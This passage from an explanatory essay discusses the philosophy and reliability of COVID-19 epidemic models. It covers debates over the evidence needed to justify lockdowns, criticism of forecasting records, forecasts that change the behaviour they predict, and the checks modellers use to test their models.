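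Zuchowski (2024) argues in *Rarely Just About One Model* that the choice between one general model and many local ones is too simple, since modellers usually work with families of related models. They start with the SIR model and add an exposed stage, then quarantine, then hospital patients. Comparing each version with the one before shows which addition changes the result, and so which assumption needs the most evidence.

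### How much evidence a government needs

Some philosophers have argued about whether governments had the right to act on such models. In a 2020 paper, Eric Winsberg, Jason Brennan and Chris Surprenant argued that lockdowns can be justified in principle, but that governments had not done enough to establish the facts before taking away so much freedom. They later added that Imperial's model had greatly overestimated deaths and intensive care use in Sweden and Florida. Philippe van Basshuysen and Lucie White replied in 2021 that this case rested on a faulty account of the evidence. In 2022, they and Mathias Frisch defended Britain's first lockdown and the use of models based on little data.

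The argument about Sweden is hard to settle because Report 9 gave totals only for Great Britain and the United States. Anyone who applies its model to Sweden has to decide which simulated policy Sweden's resembled and assume how careful Swedes would have been regardless of policy.

The larger disagreement is over whether inaction needs justifying as well as restrictions. Winsberg and Harvard use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of accepting a false claim, and say we should demand more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. That is sensible, but in March 2020 a mistake in either direction could do great harm. Infections were doubling every few days, so waiting for better data was also risky. People who think only restrictions need justifying will still want to wait.

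The critics' case is stronger for the months that followed. Once a lockdown has pushed infections down, waiting for evidence is much less dangerous, and researchers can run antibody surveys and compare countries. Weak evidence may therefore be enough to justify a brief emergency measure but not enough to justify renewing it.

In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, John Ioannidis, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner criticized the models' forecasting record. They blamed bad data, wrong assumptions, results that changed enormously with small changes in the inputs, and groupthink. Nassim Taleb and colleagues replied that a single predicted number is the wrong thing to judge when outcomes can be extreme, because a government has to prepare for the worst plausible outcomes rather than the most likely one. Results from the forecast hubs later supported both sides, since their combined forecasts were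 useful for deaths but often poor for cases.

Holmdahl and Buckee (2020) argue in *Wrong but Useful* that statistical forecasts are useful for predicting a few weeks ahead, while mechanistic models let people explore possibilities that are hard to judge by intuition. For example, distancing can shrink an epidemic but leaves most people susceptible. Holmdahl and Buckee therefore warned in May 2020 that almost every country risked a resurgence when it reopened, even though nobody knew how long immunity lasted or how many infections had no symptoms. Many countries soon had second waves.

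That is a good example of a useful result from a model with very uncertain inputs. Their conclusion that models should guide policy if people use them "appropriately" is harder to apply, because the critics complained that governments had not done so.

### Projections that change behaviour

*What's Missing in Pandemic Models*, a 2020 Nautilus essay by the philosopher Jonathan Fuller, describes how people's caution rises and falls with the disease. Modellers can allow for that, but people may also react to the projection itself, which is harder to represent and is a problem weather models don't have.

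Suppose that 100,000 people would die if nobody published a forecast, and that every 10,000 deaths in a published forecast frighten people enough to prevent 6,000. If modellers forecast 100,000 deaths, only 40,000 people die. If they forecast 20,000, 88,000 people die. The only forecast that comes true is 62,500, because it prevents 37,500 deaths. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that such a self-consistent forecast exists under fairly general conditions, provided that the forecaster knows how people will react, which in practice nobody knows precisely.

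In this example, the forecast of 62,500 would score full marks and the forecast of 100,000 would score very poorly, although the higher forecast saved 22,500 more lives. This creates a temptation to exaggerate, but exaggerating is a bad idea even if the only aim is to save lives, because people who notice will react less to the next warning. *Predictions, Uncertainty, and Collective Epistemic Work* reports that governments stockpiled antiviral drugs after WHO overestimated the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and that the overestimate led critics to ask whether WHO had faked its projections to help the drug industry. It is better to publish a conditional projection and state the condition prominently.

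Modellers can also use the effect to excuse any failed projection, but that excuse doesn't work for a forecast of next week's deaths, or for a decline that began before publication, as in Liberia in 2014.

### Checks that modellers use

Holmdahl and Buckee suggest that outsiders ask what a model is for, what period it covers, and what it assumes about immunity and contacts. They also suggest asking which data it uses, since counts of confirmed cases depend on testing, and whether it describes the place in question or places in general. Finally, they suggest checking that its uncertainty grows further into the future, as it should. The uncertainty in IHME's first COVID-19 model did not grow in this way.

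Fuller recommends asking a question from the philosopher Alex Broadbent, "What could possibly go wrong?" Broadbent suggests listing the ways a prediction could turn out to be false, then looking for evidence against each. Antibody surveys provided such a test of the Oxford group's suggestion that much of Britain had already caught COVID-19.

Modellers have more technical checks, and each has a blind spot:

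| Check | What modellers do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | Vary the uncertain inputs and see how far the result moves | Mistakes in the model's structure |
| Simple benchmark | Compare a complex model with a short calculation or a flat line | Wrong inputs that both of them use |
| Different models | Ask several teams the same question | Assumptions that all the teams share |
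| Independent data | Test the model on facts that they didn't use to fit it | Effects of policies that nobody has tried |
| Rerun | Put the real inputs into the old model afterwards | Errors that happen to cancel out |
| Open code and data | Let outsiders repeat and change the calculation | False assumptions that outsiders also accept |

Modellers can also combine models, giving more weight to the assumptions they trust. *A Bayesian Ensemble Approach for Epidemiological Projections* (2015) applied this to foot-and-mouth disease, with and without the neighbour cull. The weights show how much the modellers trust each assumption, but choosing them still requires judgement.

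Sensitivity analysis is most useful when modellers ask how wrong an assumption would have to be to change their recommendation, not just the model's estimate. In Report 9, the best mitigation policy needed at least eight times the available critical care beds, so moderate errors in the inputs could not have made it safe. In the foot-and-mouth example, changing Re from 0.9 to 0.95 reversed the answer.
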